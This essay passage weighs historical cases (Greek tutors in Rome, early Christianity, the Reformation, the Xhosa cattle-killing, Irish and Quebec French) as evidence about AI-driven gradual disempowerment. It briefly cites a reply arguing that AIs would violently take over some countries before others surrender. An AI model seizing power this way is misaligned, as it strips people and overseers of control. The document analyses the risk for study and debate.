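The reversal in Kuran's model matters because he assumes power depends on public support. He weights some people's support more heavily, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a farmer in a remote village. If AI systems ran the police and the army, the lieutenant would count for much less, and a government might survive all ten people turning against it. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state to predict unrest and stop it early. It might also learn what people privately think from their conversations with AI assistants. The government would then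 know about the seven opponents, while each of them still felt nearly alone.

### Choosing among old ideas

Governments rarely invent the beliefs they promote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) argue in *Non-Modernization* that a society has a fairly stable stock of cultural elements, such as respect for elders or the ideal of a virtuous ruler, which people can combine in different ways. Those who hold political power favour the combinations that justify it, which makes it easier for them to keep.

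Their main example is China. Confucius taught that a well-run society depends on virtuous leaders. The imperial state chose its officials through examinations on Confucian texts, so it could decide which interpretation ambitious people had to learn. It combined Confucianism with a harsher tradition whose founder, Lord Shang, wrote that "when the people are weak the state is strong". Together, the two traditions made obedience seem natural. But Taiwan inherited the same Confucian culture and has been a democracy for about thirty years, so the old texts did not require obedience.

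In *Culture, Institutions, and Social Equilibria*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2025) add that such combinations can change within a few years even when their elements do not. In seventeenth-century England, royalists and their opponents both appealed to the Bible and to old English custom, but part of the population quickly went from believing that God had appointed the king to believing that power belongs to the people. Acemoglu and Robinson criticise models in which values change only a little in each generation. The transmission model used earlier to show how voters might come to abolish human judges is one of these, so if they are right, it may understate how fast a value could collapse or return.

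Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the change in England followed a shift in wealth and power. Merchants and a new class of farmers had grown rich and wanted a say in politics, and talk of resisting the king spread once resistance had become practical. Marx and Engels would have agreed with this explanation. But Acemoglu and Robinson also find it hard to imagine so many people entering politics without the new philosophy. In some places, cultural beliefs help to prevent chiefs from becoming kings. On the Melanesian island of Kitava, for example, a myth tells of a man whose magic made him richer and stronger than his neighbours, until his own brothers and nephews killed him.

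This suggests that states have been limited to working with ideas people already recognised, which a rival could also rearrange. Some cultures are harder to rearrange, such as traditional India's, where caste tied together religion, work and social rank. AI might loosen the limit, because a government whose AI systems wrote most of what children read could introduce new ideas and let old ones fall out of use. That would make a later reversal like Taiwan's more difficult.

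### What governments ask of AI models

Governments have already started to say which values AI models may express. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and his order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The order covers only what the government buys, so a company could sell a different model to everybody else, though it may be cheaper to train one model for both.

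A state can also influence AI models without giving orders to the companies that make them. In 2025 the sociologist Hannah Waight and colleagues reported that material from China's state-coordinated media is common in the Chinese-language text that developers train models on. Commercial models had memorised some of its distinctive phrases. When the researchers trained an open model further on such material, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also answered political questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English.

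Censorship probably helps here, because it removes the articles that would have balanced the official ones. The effect extends abroad, so someone in Vancouver who asks an American chatbot about Chinese politics in Chinese may get an answer that a foreign government has helped to shape. That person still has a Canadian income and a Canadian vote. The effect is small, and what it does to people's beliefs is unclear. The person can also switch to English or read a newspaper, so this is some way from disempowerment. But it is one of the clearer examples of how people could lose cultural influence while keeping their economic and political power.

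The Chinese studies show more clearly that money alone does not protect culture. Acemoglu and Robinson cite an estimate that China's middle class had reached 730 million people by 2016. This growing wealth did not make the country democratic, as many political scientists had expected it would. Students whose families were getting richer still learned from textbooks that the party had designed, and most did not look past the firewall when they could. But these students had little political power to begin with, so their case leaves open whether a public with real elections could lose its culture in the same way.

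People can lose cultural influence without state control. Sinclair replaced local politics with national stories without any official telling it to, and companies compete for clicks without government instructions. The state matters more for whether people can recover that influence. People who lose it to a company can ask their government for labels, ownership rules or money for alternatives. But if they lose it to a government that also pays their income, they would have to organise against that government through media it controls, and each would have more to lose by speaking first.

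## Historical cases in which culture moved before wealth and political power

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose control of culture while incomes and elections hold up. History has no exact precedent, because people have always passed culture on themselves. But ideas have sometimes spread against the wishes of the rich and powerful, and in some cases wealth and political power followed. Marx and Engels would expect an earlier shift in wealth or power to have caused each of these cases, so the order of events matters.

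### Greek teachers in Rome

Rome conquered Greece in the second century BC, defeating Macedon in 168 and destroying Corinth in 146. Over the same period the Roman upper class took up Greek culture, and the poet Horace later wrote that captive Greece had captured its conqueror. Greek slaves taught senators' children, Roman playwrights reworked Greek comedies, and young men with political ambitions learned public speaking from Greeks.

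The Romans held the power but took many of their ideas from Greeks they had enslaved. This influence did little for the Greeks. Aemilius Paullus, the general who beat Macedon, gave its royal library to his sons, and a year later his army enslaved 150,000 people in Epirus, according to ancient accounts. The Greek historian Polybius became a close friend of one of those sons while living in Rome as a hostage. Families from the Greek-speaking east did not enter the Senate in significant numbers until more than two centuries later, and they were rich landowners who had prospered under Roman rule.

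The Romans kept control of their culture too. In 186 BC the Senate suppressed the cult of Bacchus, which had come from the Greek world. The historian Livy reports that more than seven thousand people had taken part and that the authorities executed many of them. In 161 BC the Senate told a magistrate to expel philosophers and teachers of rhetoric from the city, but the teachers came back because other senators wanted them for their sons. Cato the Elder thought Greek learning would corrupt young Romans, but he lost the argument to members of his own class, who accepted that learning knowingly and could have refused it.

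So people can shape the culture of those who are richer and more powerful without disempowering anyone. The Roman case also gives some support to Davidson, who expects people who own AIs to stay in charge even if AIs make most of their culture. Roman masters owned their tutors and stayed in charge for centuries. But owning a tutor did not let a father decide what his son would admire, and ownership might have protected the Romans less if the tutors had taught things that no Roman could check.

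### Christianity before Constantine

Christianity spread for almost three centuries without state support. The emperors and city elites who held power worshipped the traditional gods, and some emperors persecuted Christians, most severely Diocletian from 303. In 312 Constantine became the first emperor to support them.

In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark estimated how fast early Christianity grew. He assumed there were about 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and about 6 million in 300, roughly a tenth of the Roman Empire, according to *How Many Christians Were There* by the New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman. That required growth of about 40% a decade, so every ten believers had to convert only four more people between them in ten years, as Ehrman notes in *The Rate of Christian Growth*. At that rate, there would have been about 7,400 Christians in the year 100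 and 210,000 in 200. The Mormon church has grown at about the same rate since its founding, so Stark saw no need for miracles or mass conversions to explain this growth.

Stark had no census, so he drew a smooth curve between two guesses at the number of Christians. The growth rate does not depend much on either guess. Ehrman prefers to start with about 20 followers soon after Jesus's death and reach 6 million in 312, which requires growth of 56% a decade. Starting with 40 followers lowers that to just under 53%, and halving the final figure would have the same effect.

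A bigger problem is that a constant growth rate hides any speeding up or slowing down. Stark thought the epidemics of the second and third centuries helped Christians, who nursed one another and so survived more often. The third century also brought civil war and inflation. Material loss may therefore have contributed to Christianity's growth, but a constant-rate curve can't show whether that growth was faster in bad decades.

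The curve also cannot show whether Christians would have become a majority without Constantine. If growth had continued at 40% per decade, they would have made up 52.9% of the Roman world by 350, according to figures from Stark's book reported by Englewood Review of Books. But the same curve passes the empire's whole population of about 60 million before 370, so growth had to slow at some point. A more realistic model would make converts harder to find as fewer non-Christians remain, for example by letting the ratio of Christians to everyone else grow at a steady rate, starting at 1:9 in the year 300.

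| Growth in the ratio per decade | Christians reach half the empire |
|---|---|
| 40% | about 365 |
| 20% | about 420 |
| 10% | about 530 |

Imperial favour might have made almost no difference to when Christians became a majority, or it might have brought that date forward by more than a century. This depends on how fast the church would have kept growing without an emperor's support, which nobody knows.

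The historian Peter Heather thinks the emperors were decisive in making the Roman Empire Christian. *Christendom*, his book reviewed in The New York Review of Books, describes a state too weak to force a belief on its subjects but good at handing out favours. Anyone who wanted a post or a hearing needed a patron, and the patron needed to please the court. Once emperors made clear they would ignore petitions from pagans and heretics, the upper class soon conformed. Theodosius I, who reigned from 379 to 395, began to reserve public office and the full privileges of citizenship for Christians who accepted the official creed. In Heather's view, the empire began to turn Christian in earnest only then. Similar pressure later worked on the clergy. A document found in Laon Cathedral shows that in 484 a fifth of the Catholic bishops in Vandal-ruled North Africa had joined the Vandals' rival church.

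The reviewer thinks this account makes ordinary believers too passive. In about 270, an Egyptian farmer named Anthony followed a Gospel command to sell everything and give to the poor, decades before any emperor would have rewarded him for it. In the fifth century, Patrick built up a church in Ireland, outside the Roman Empire. Some recent historians also hold that Christianity was firmly established before Constantine and that the emperors' religious laws had little effect until the sixth century.

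On either view, Christianity won a great many followers before it could offer them wealth or office. This supports a weak form of onset, because a culture changed course without the state's help. It also supports order, at least for those who kept to the old gods. In 300 such people held nearly every office in the empire, and a century later the law barred them from office. Constantine had converted, and his successors used the state to bring about much of the remaining change. Most aristocratic families kept their position by converting, and the church absorbed many of their values as they did so. A Marxist could fairly reply that much the same class continued to rule after changing its religion.

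### Printers, princes and monasteries

Princes, city councils and a rich Church held most of the wealth and power in Germany when Martin Luther, a university professor, attacked the sale of indulgences in 1517. The ruler of Saxony soon protected him, and he could use the printing press, which had spread through German cities since the 1450s.

Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014) tested how much printing presses contributed to the Reformation. Cities with presses also tended to be bigger and better educated, which would have skewed a simple comparison with other cities, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked. Printers spread outwards from Mainz, so a closer city was more likely to have a press, regardless of its religious views. Rubin estimates that having at least one press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant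 by 1600. The method assumes that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. This is open to some doubt, since Mainz also lay in a politically divided region where a city could defy its overlords more easily.

Marx and Engels could cite the Reformation as evidence that material conditions shape ideas, because it followed a change in how people made books. The printing press was a new means of "mental production", and it put the copying of ideas in the hands of tradesmen who printed whatever sold. Still, nobody in Germany had to lose income or office for the Reformation to begin.

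Rulers took control of the Reformation fairly soon. From 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let most princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. In *Adopting a New Religion* (2012), Davide Cantoni found that territories close to Wittenberg, where Luther taught, were much more likely to turn Protestant. He argues that breaking with the old church was dangerous while its legal status was uncertain, so a ruler was safer if powerful neighbours had already done it. Another possible explanation is that Luther's ideas weakened with distance. Cantoni tested his explanation against the dates on which each territory changed. On this account, the princes resemble the people in Kuran's model, who speak out only once enough others have.

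Rulers also stood to gain from a second church. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (2018), by Cantoni, Jeremiah Dittmar and Noam Yuchtman, describes a bargain in which the Church gave rulers legitimacy and rulers let it control great wealth in return. While there was only one church, it could demand a lot. A second church let rulers get legitimacy while conceding less, and Protestant rulers closed monasteries and took their property. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly went into administration instead of the church, and students moved from theology to subjects that prepared them for government jobs. Builders put up more palaces and offices and fewer religious buildings. Cantoni and colleagues found that earlier economic or cultural differences between the territories did not account for these shifts.

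In the Reformation, the best-documented case of culture moving first, a religious change led to a large transfer of wealth and power, but the winners already had armies. In 1524 and 1525 German peasants drew on the new preaching to demand an end to serfdom and the right to choose their own pastors. The princes crushed the revolt and killed tens of thousands of people, with Luther's encouragement. Luther's ideas spread through the press and the pulpit, but they changed who held land and power mainly where a ruler with soldiers wanted that change.

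### Voltaire's readers at court

Kulveit has used the British monarchy as an example of how people can lose power they still formally hold. Officials have collected customs for the crown since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. Officials still act in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer decides what they collect or how the money is spent.

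A reply under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed when he tried the same. Britain lost its American colonies over unpopular taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI. British kings gave up the rest of their powers when Parliament asked, but only after these events. By analogy, the reply argues, AIs would violently take over some countries and the others would then surrender, which is much closer to a traditional AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

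One commenter argued that writers such as Voltaire had won over some aristocrats, but conceded that the threat of revolution had mattered more. Another thinks the king's job disappeared. In this account, medieval kings claimed complete power but depended on great landowners, who accepted a royal court because it let them settle disputes with relatively little bloodshed. As kings acquired the power they had long claimed, the old reason for having them went away.

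In France, the crown's finances failed first. By 1788, debt payments made up about half of royal spending. Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General, an assembly that had not met since 1614, because he could not raise enough in taxes without it. Merchants and lawyers outside the nobility had also been growing richer for decades.

Voltaire's books are harder to connect with the Revolution that followed. He died in 1778, and he had usually hoped for a strong king who would carry out reforms. In 1771 he sided with the crown against the *parlements*, the law courts that resisted royal orders. A courtier persuaded by Voltaire might have wanted less power for the Church and more for the king. The historian Roger Chartier has suggested that the revolutionaries chose Enlightenment writers as their founders afterwards, to give the Revolution a respectable ancestry.

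The night of 4 August 1789 comes closest to what the commenter had in mind. One after another, nobles in the new National Assembly renounced feudal dues, tax exemptions and other privileges. Peasants had spent the previous weeks attacking manor houses and burning the records of what they owed, so fear explains the timing. It explains less well why the nobles also gave up privileges that the peasants were not attacking. Ideas may have influenced how far they went, much as Weber argued that ideas determine the direction in which interests push people. This is only weak evidence that culture moved first, since the crown had already run out of money and the nobles were already in danger.

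### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Unlike these cases, Kulveit's example of the Xhosa shows a culture ruining the people who adopted it. In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse, who was guarding fields against birds in what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape, met two strangers who gave the names of men long dead. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, by the historian Jeff Peires (1987), reports their message that the dead would rise if the Xhosa killed their cattle, stopped planting and gave up witchcraft. The Xhosa king, Sarhili, believed it. Over thirteen months about 85% of Xhosa men killed their cattle, some 400,000 in all, and destroyed their corn. About 40,000 people starved, and at least another 40,000 left home to look for food.

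By then, wars with the Cape Colony in 1812 and 1819 had already cost the Xhosa large tracts of land, and Britain had annexed about half of Xhosaland in 1847 (Peires, 1986, *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*). In the war of 1850–53, British troops burned crops and seized cattle, leaving many families without a calf or a bag of seed. Sir George Grey, who arrived as governor in late 1854, then placed British magistrates over the chiefs.

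A ship carrying Friesian bulls brought lungsickness to southern Africa in 1853. The disease had no cure, and infected animals could look healthy for months. Chief Phatho lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. The Xhosa believed that serious sickness had a moral cause. According to the prophecy, witchcraft had defiled the herds, and people would have to kill them before clean cattle could take their place.

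Peires calls lungsickness a necessary cause of the movement, and the way the cattle-killing spread supports this. Chief Anta's remote herds escaped the disease, and his was the only Xhosa chiefdom that took no part. Chief Feni opposed the killing for almost a year, but he began to slaughter his own cattle when they fell sick in April 1857, although the prophecy had already failed several times. Peires's comparison of the leading chiefs shows, however, that the disease was not enough by itself.

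| Chiefs | Land after the frontier wars | Lungsickness | Response to the prophecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarhili, Mhala, Phatho | Unchanged | Heavy | Believed |
| Maqoma, Bhotomane | Severe losses | Heavy | Believed |
| Sandile, Feni | Severe losses | Arrived late | Wavered |
| Anta | Severe losses | Light | Refused |
| Dyani Tshatshu | Unchanged | Heavy | Refused |
| Kama, Toyise | Gained | Heavy | Refused |
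| Mfengu chiefs, allies of the colony | Large gains | Heavy | Refused |

Peires points out that the three chiefs who took the lead had lost no land in the latest war, so lost land cannot have been the direct cause. Gaining land seems to have mattered more. Every chief who had gained land refused, however many cattle died. Among the chiefs who had gained none and were hit hard by the disease, only Dyani Tshatshu refused, and he was a Christian. The prophecy appealed most to people who were losing their herds and had no stake in the colony's success.

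Other historians think Peires makes too much of the disease. Slingers (2022), in *Nongqawuse's Prophecies Revisited*, argues that scholars have treated Xhosa religion as a by-product of hardship. She cites research by Christian Andreas, who found that the colonial figures for cattle deaths are unreliable, that some households lost few animals or none, and that the disease broke out among the Xhosa more than a year before the killing began. Bradford and Qotole (2008), in *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)*, translated a debate from an 1888 Xhosa newspaper that mentions the epidemic in a single sentence. One of its writers, W. W. Gqoba, who had interviewed elders, paid far more attention to *ubuthi*, the poison or witchcraft that people blamed for deaths.

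The delay seems a minor difficulty, because by October 1855 five prophets in the infected districts were already telling people to slaughter their cattle. A better objection, drawn from the Xhosa accounts, is that people had to interpret the disease before it could lead them to act, and they did so through their religion. Some Mfengu owners reportedly lost 90% or more of their cattle to the same disease, yet almost none of them killed the rest.

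The famine left the Xhosa unable to resist, but they lost their land because the colony decided to take it. Officials claimed that the chiefs had organised the cattle-killing to start a war, and Grey's government took most of Xhosaland on what Bradford and Qotole call "spurious grounds". Peires, in *The Late Great Plot* (1985), concludes that the story of a chiefs' plot reveals a great deal about Grey but nothing about the Xhosa. The government gave almost all of the Xhosa's remaining land to white settlers and its own black clients. More than 29,000 Xhosa had registered to work in the colony by the end of 1857. Bouch, in *The Mfengu revisited*, summarises the historian Jack Lewis's view that people who could no longer feed themselves had to take colonial jobs, accept colonial administrators and pay taxes in cash.

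Peires notes that most Xhosa blamed the whole episode on a plot by Grey. The historian JJ Klaas similarly argues in Daily Maverick (2025) that the cattle disease was part of a new strategy of conquest after war had failed to defeat the Xhosa. But the disease arrived a year before Grey. Nicholas (2025), replying to Klaas, accepts that the disease contributed to the disaster but doubts that it was the only cause of so many deaths.

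### Why nobody believes the prophecy now

Most of the Xhosa community survived the famine, although Kulveit writes that the belief died with the community it destroyed. Slingers quotes an estimate by Helen Bradford that the movement swayed 200,000 people, so roughly four in five would have survived. A commenter on *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* points out that there are now more than nine million Xhosa. The survivors could have kept believing, but they had seen the prophecy fail. Nongqawuse first promised the resurrection for August 1856, and believers were disappointed again in November, January, February and May. They blamed each failure on neighbours who had kept their cattle, until hunger ended the movement.

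A vaguer version of the hope lasted, with no set date that could pass and prove it wrong. The spirits had spoken in the name of the Broad-Chested One, a title for God or Christ that an earlier Xhosa prophet had made popular. In 1888, a Xhosa historian was still writing that the Broad-Chested One was coming to deliver people from the government.

The Xhosa case is weaker evidence for the survival check than Kulveit suggests. It shows a different check, in which people drop a belief once they can see that it has failed. This check doesn't depend on anyone dying, and it could still work even if AIs spread the belief. But it would do little against successionism, which makes no promises that its followers could see fail.

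Kulveit also thinks the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle, and this is probably right. Women, who could hope to escape hard labour and a low position, overwhelmingly supported the movement. Chief Kama, who opposed it, lost most of his followers to a nephew who backed it. But some people obeyed without believing. Gqoba wrote that relatives threatened some people with spears, and one of Sarhili's councillors, Gxabagxaba, said he was killing his cattle only because his chief had ordered it. A secret ballot might have been closer than the 85% figure suggests, though it's hard to imagine the other side winning.

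The case fits less well with Kulveit's claim that economic power doesn't help people whose preferences culture has hijacked. Wealthy men formed the core of the unbelievers. In Sandile's chiefdom, 6 of the 28 second-ranking headmen (21%) were unbelievers, compared with 5–10% of people overall. One leading unbeliever, Soga, had for years sold his meat and corn instead of sharing them as custom required. Peires thinks the belief would have "starved" among people who had plenty.

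Wealth gave only limited protection. Rich men who owed their cattle to a chief tended to follow him, and seven of Mhala's ten great councillors eventually killed their herds under pressure from believers. Wealth seems to have protected people mainly when they had earned it independently and could withstand their neighbours' anger. This case supports Davidson's view that rich people can resist a harmful culture more than it supports Kulveit's view, but only for individuals, whose resistance did not save their society.

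The cattle-killing does not support onset, because the Xhosa had already lost much of their land and cattle to conquest and disease. It partly supports order, because within thirteen months a belief helped to break a resistance to the colony that had lasted nearly eighty years. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) calls the damage irreversible, although the Xhosa fought the colony again in 1877–78. The case does not support persistence, because people stopped believing the prophecy within about a year, while the loss of land lasted far longer.

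It is also doubtful that the Xhosa had lost control of their culture. They made the prophecy from their own religion and ideas they had taken from missionaries, and spread it themselves. Believers and unbelievers argued about it in almost every chiefdom, and sometimes within the same family. The Xhosa made a disastrous choice, but nobody else had taken over their beliefs in the way AI systems might if they wrote and passed on most of a society's ideas.

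## Historical cases in which culture lagged behind wealth and political power

The Xhosa's belief in the prophecy faded much sooner than their material losses did. Elsewhere, culture has changed more slowly than wealth and political power. Some peoples kept their language and religion for a century or more after others took their wealth and government. Some later regained wealth and self-government but could not recover their old culture. Marx and Engels could accept either outcome, since ideas that depend on material power may take time to follow it. But a delay of several generations matters a great deal to the people who live through it, and it makes the order of events harder to interpret.

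### A model of dying languages

Census takers have counted the speakers of minority languages for well over a century, so language is one of the few parts of culture whose decline researchers can compare with a formula. Abrams and Strogatz (2003) proposed a simple one in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*. Everyone in the model speaks one of two languages, and people sometimes switch. A language attracts people if many others speak it and it has high status, by which Abrams and Strogatz mean the social or economic opportunities it offers.

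Let *x* be the share of people who speak a language and *s* its status relative to its rival, whose status is 1 − *s*. The share changes at the rate

*dx/dt* = *c*[(1 − *x*)*x*ᵃ*s* − *x*(1 − *x*)ᵃ(1 − *s*)]

The first term in the bracket is the flow of people who take up the language, and the second is the flow of people who give it up. The constant *c* sets the speed, and *a* determines how much people favour the more widely spoken language. Abrams and Strogatz fitted the formula to data from 42 regions of Peru, Scotland, Wales, Bolivia, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. They found that *a* was fairly similar everywhere, averaging 1.31.

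Suppose a language has a status of 0.4 against its rival's 0.6, and set *c* to 1. If 70% of people speak it, then in one unit of time about 75 people in every 1,000 take it up and 87 give it up, so it shrinks. If 85% speak it, 48 take it up and 42 give it up, so it grows. The two flows balance when

*x*/(1 − *x*) = [(1 − *s*)/*s*]^(1/(*a* − 1))

Here (1 − *s*)/*s* is 1.5 and the exponent is 1/0.31, or about 3.2. The right-hand side is then about 3.7, so *x* is 3.7/4.7, or 79%. A language with this status survives only if it starts with more than 79% of speakers, in which case it replaces the other language.

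The same equation gives the status that a language needs in order to hold its ground.

| Share of people who speak it | Relative status needed |
|---|---|
| 79% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.66 |
| 1.5% | 0.79 |

Even in a model where culture depends on opportunity, cultural loss can outlast the inequality that caused it. A language that only 10% of people speak needs about twice the status of its rival to survive there. If a conquered people's language falls to that level and the people then win back full equality, so that both languages offer the same opportunities, the smaller language still dies out because there are so few people to speak it with.

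The model fits the historical curves well, but the fit leaves open whether economic opportunity caused the decline. Abrams and Strogatz did not measure status from wages or laws. They chose the values of *s*, *a*, *c* and the starting share that best matched each curve, so the fit shows only that decline has roughly this shape. They also reconstructed part of the history of Quechua in Peru indirectly, from the share of Catholic masses offered in Quechua. The 79% threshold is sensitive to *a*, which had a standard deviation of 0.25. It falls to 67% if *a* is 1.56 and rises above 99% if *a* is 1.06.

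*Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages* reports fitted status values of 0.26 to 0.46 for the declining languages. With *a* at 1.31, such languages would need between 63% and 97% of the population to survive. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017), a review of this research, calls the result "bad news for minority languages". Two languages of unequal status could coexist stably only if *a* were below 1, and the fitted values are well above 1.

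However, many bilingual societies exist. Abrams and Strogatz reply that their two language groups mostly lived apart until recently, so the competition has only just begun. Galicia, in north-western Spain, has a bilingual majority alongside people who speak only Galician or only Castilian Spanish. Mira's *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* added bilingual people to the model, along with a parameter for how similar the two languages are. The best fit gave Galician a status of only 0.26, yet in this version both languages can last if they are similar enough for people to keep both easily. In another version with bilingual people, one language still died out unless somebody intervened, so bilingualism alone may not be enough. *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (2015) reports that a language with lower status overall can also survive alongside a stronger one in some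 extended models.

Abrams and Strogatz also found that a bilingual society can be stable if a government raises a language's status as its number of speakers falls. By the table above, a language would settle at 30% of the population if its status rose above 0.57 whenever less than 30% spoke it and fell below 0.57 whenever more did. They cite French in Quebec as a case where policy has slowed a language's decline.

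### Irish after independence

The Irish lost their land and government to English-speaking rulers long before they lost their language. Catholics owned about three-fifths of Irish land in 1641 and about a seventh by 1703, and the courts, Parliament and most large landlords used English. Yet perhaps half of the population still spoke Irish around 1800. For at least a century, then, most of the rural poor spoke a language that gave them almost no access to wealth or office.

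The language then declined quickly. State-funded schools taught in English from 1831. The famine that began in 1845 killed about a million people and drove at least as many abroad. It was worst in poor western districts where people spoke Irish. The 1851 census counted about 1.5 million Irish speakers, a little under a quarter of the population. Many parents wanted English for their children, who would need it in Dublin, Liverpool or Boston. Daniel O'Connell, an Irish speaker who led the campaign for Catholic rights, said he did not regret the change, because English was more useful.

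After independence in 1922, the Irish state tried to revive the Irish language. It made Irish a national language, required schools to teach it and, for decades, required it for many public jobs. Ireland also became rich, and its incomes have been comparable to Britain's for about a generation. Irish has still not recovered, which suggests that culture does not necessarily return when political power and wealth do.

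*Irish Language and the Gaeltacht*, published by Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO), reports that about 1.87 million people, or 40% of those aged three and over, said in the 2022 census that they could speak Irish. But only 71,968 of them, about 1.5% of the population, spoke it daily outside the education system. Almost 473,000 never spoke it, and another 554,000 spoke it only in education. More than half of those who could speak Irish said they did not speak it well. The number of daily speakers had fallen for the second census in a row, according to the Irish Times' *Fall in percentage of daily Irish speakers but greater proficiency among youth* (2023).

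Two-thirds of people aged 6 to 19 could speak Irish, compared with 47% of those aged 20 to 24 and 30% of those aged 30 to 34. So the state can teach most children some Irish, but most of them stop using it when they leave school. The Chinese textbook reform changed students' views for years, but a language is harder to keep than a view because it is of little use to a person whose friends don't speak it.

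The share of people who can speak Irish has also fallen in the Gaeltacht, the mostly western districts that the state recognises as Irish-speaking, from 69% in 2011 to 66% in 2022. This is partly because the population there grew by 7% between 2016 and 2022, while the number of Irish speakers grew by 2%. Only about 20,000 people in the Gaeltacht spoke Irish daily, and more than 70% of the country's daily speakers now live elsewhere, mostly surrounded by people who use English.

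This is good evidence for persistence, because the Irish disliked a change in their culture, won a state and tried for a century to undo the change, but mostly failed. In the model, a language that 1.5% of people use needs a status of nearly 0.8, almost four times that of its rival, to gain speakers. No Irish government could have made Irish that much more useful than English.

A materialist could reply that Ireland's independence did not make Irish more valuable to its speakers. English remained the language of Britain and the United States, where Irish people traded and emigrated, and later of the American companies that brought much of Ireland's wealth. On this view, the material pressure to speak English continued after independence, though different people applied it. That seems right as far as it goes, but it means that "regaining economic power" has to cover more than income, because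 the Irish grew rich partly by speaking English.

The loss was limited to the language. Irish writers, musicians and sports clubs have flourished, mostly in English, and voters could fund many more Irish-language schools if they wanted to. Most seem content with a language that their ancestors adopted under pressure. A people can sometimes reverse such a loss. Hebrew became an everyday language again in the early twentieth century, after many centuries in which hardly anybody had spoken it at home. But the Jewish settlers who revived it came from many countries and needed a common language, whereas the Irish already had one.

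### French Quebec before and after 1960

French speakers in Quebec were economically weaker than their English-speaking neighbours for about two centuries but kept their language. Britain conquered New France in 1760, but in 1774 it let the colonists keep French civil law and the Catholic Church. Later British governments hoped to absorb them into an English-speaking majority but failed. The Church ran their schools, families were large, and from 1867 French speakers could control Quebec's provincial legislature because they made up about four-fifths of the population.

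In the 1960s, Canada's Royal Commission on Bilingualism and Biculturalism studied inequality between Canadians of French and British origin. *The Work World*, its volume on jobs and incomes, reports from the 1961 census that people of French origin across Canada earned about 80% as much as people of British origin, or $980 a year less, and had two fewer years of schooling. Among men, 6% of those of French origin had attended university, compared with 13% of those of British origin. In Quebec, firms owned by French speakers produced 15% of manufacturing output, and people who spoke only English had the highest incomes.

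The income gap between English and French speakers in Quebec lay mainly at the top. Donovan and Bell (2024), in *Income Disparities Between Quebec's English Speakers and Francophones Over Time*, report that French speakers earned on average 30–40% less in the early twentieth century. However, a few very rich families of British origin raised the English-speaking average. In 1961, English speakers in the lowest-earning 71% of the population earned no more than French speakers did. A French-speaking labourer in Montreal therefore had less to gain by changing language than the averages suggest.

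The commissioners thought culture needed money because people had to earn enough to buy books and records, study in their own language and support their cultural institutions. This resembles Davidson's argument that people who can pay for culture will keep control of it. But comparing Quebec with the rest of Canada suggests that money was not the main protection. Albouy (2008), in *The Wage Gap between Francophones and Anglophones*, found that in 1970 French-speaking men earned about 27 points less than English-speaking men inside Quebec and only about 10 points less outside it. Yet French has survived much less well outside Quebec, where almost two-thirds of French speakers work in English and more than a third speak English at home. French speakers there lacked a majority, a legislature and a full set of institutions in their own language.

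French also protected Quebec's culture from influences spread by money and technology. *The Work World* notes that American business and media affected all of Canada, but affected French speakers differently because they came in English. An Ontario family could read a New York magazine or watch a New York film as it was, while most families in rural Quebec needed a translation. That barrier was partly the cost of translating, which machine translation lowers, so a language could survive today while protecting much less of the culture around it.

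French speakers in Quebec began to use their provincial majority more forcefully in 1960, at the start of the Quiet Revolution. Provincial governments took over the electricity companies, expanded French-language higher education and created an investment fund that gave French-speaking businesses better access to capital. Bill 101, passed in 1977, sent most children to French schools and required firms with more than fifty employees to make French a working language. Few firms had the required certificate of compliance in 1980, but about three-quarters had one by 1995.

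Albouy found that the wage gap between French and English speakers in Quebec nearly closed between 1970 and 2000. Research he cites suggests the gap was about 15 points wider in 1960 than in 1970, though on a slightly different measure. Vaillancourt, Lemay and Vaillancourt (2007) report that French speakers' share of the ownership of Quebec's economy rose from 47% in the early 1960s to 67%. Since 2006, the typical French speaker has earned more than the typical English speaker.

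Researchers disagree about how much the language laws contributed. Donovan and Bell trace part of the change to 1943, when Quebec made school compulsory for children aged 6 to 14. Albouy estimates that more education explains over half of the narrowing across Canada. Quebec's gap also closed because English speakers there lost their advantage. Their wages fell by about 15 points relative to those of English speakers elsewhere. Nearly 200,000 English speakers, many with well-paid jobs, left the province between 1971 and 1986. *Language skills and labour income, Québec* attributes French speakers' gains between 1970 and 2010 to migration, schooling and growing ownership of the economy.

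In *Linguistic Vitality by Other Means* (2021), a note for a think tank sceptical of regulation, Geloso doubts that a government can do much directly about the number of French speakers. Geloso argues that it can instead make them better educated and richer, and that their prosperity will attract others to the language. This policy fits the Abrams–Strogatz model as well as the language laws do, because both raise the status of French. But Geloso's argument doesn't explain how French lasted until 1960 without that prosperity.

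French speakers in Quebec lost ground economically but kept their culture, which is the reverse of the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The example is limited because their loss was relative, with incomes rising for everyone, and they always had some political power. Still, their culture protected them by keeping together a group that could vote as a majority, and in the 1960s and 1970s that majority used its votes to gain economic power.

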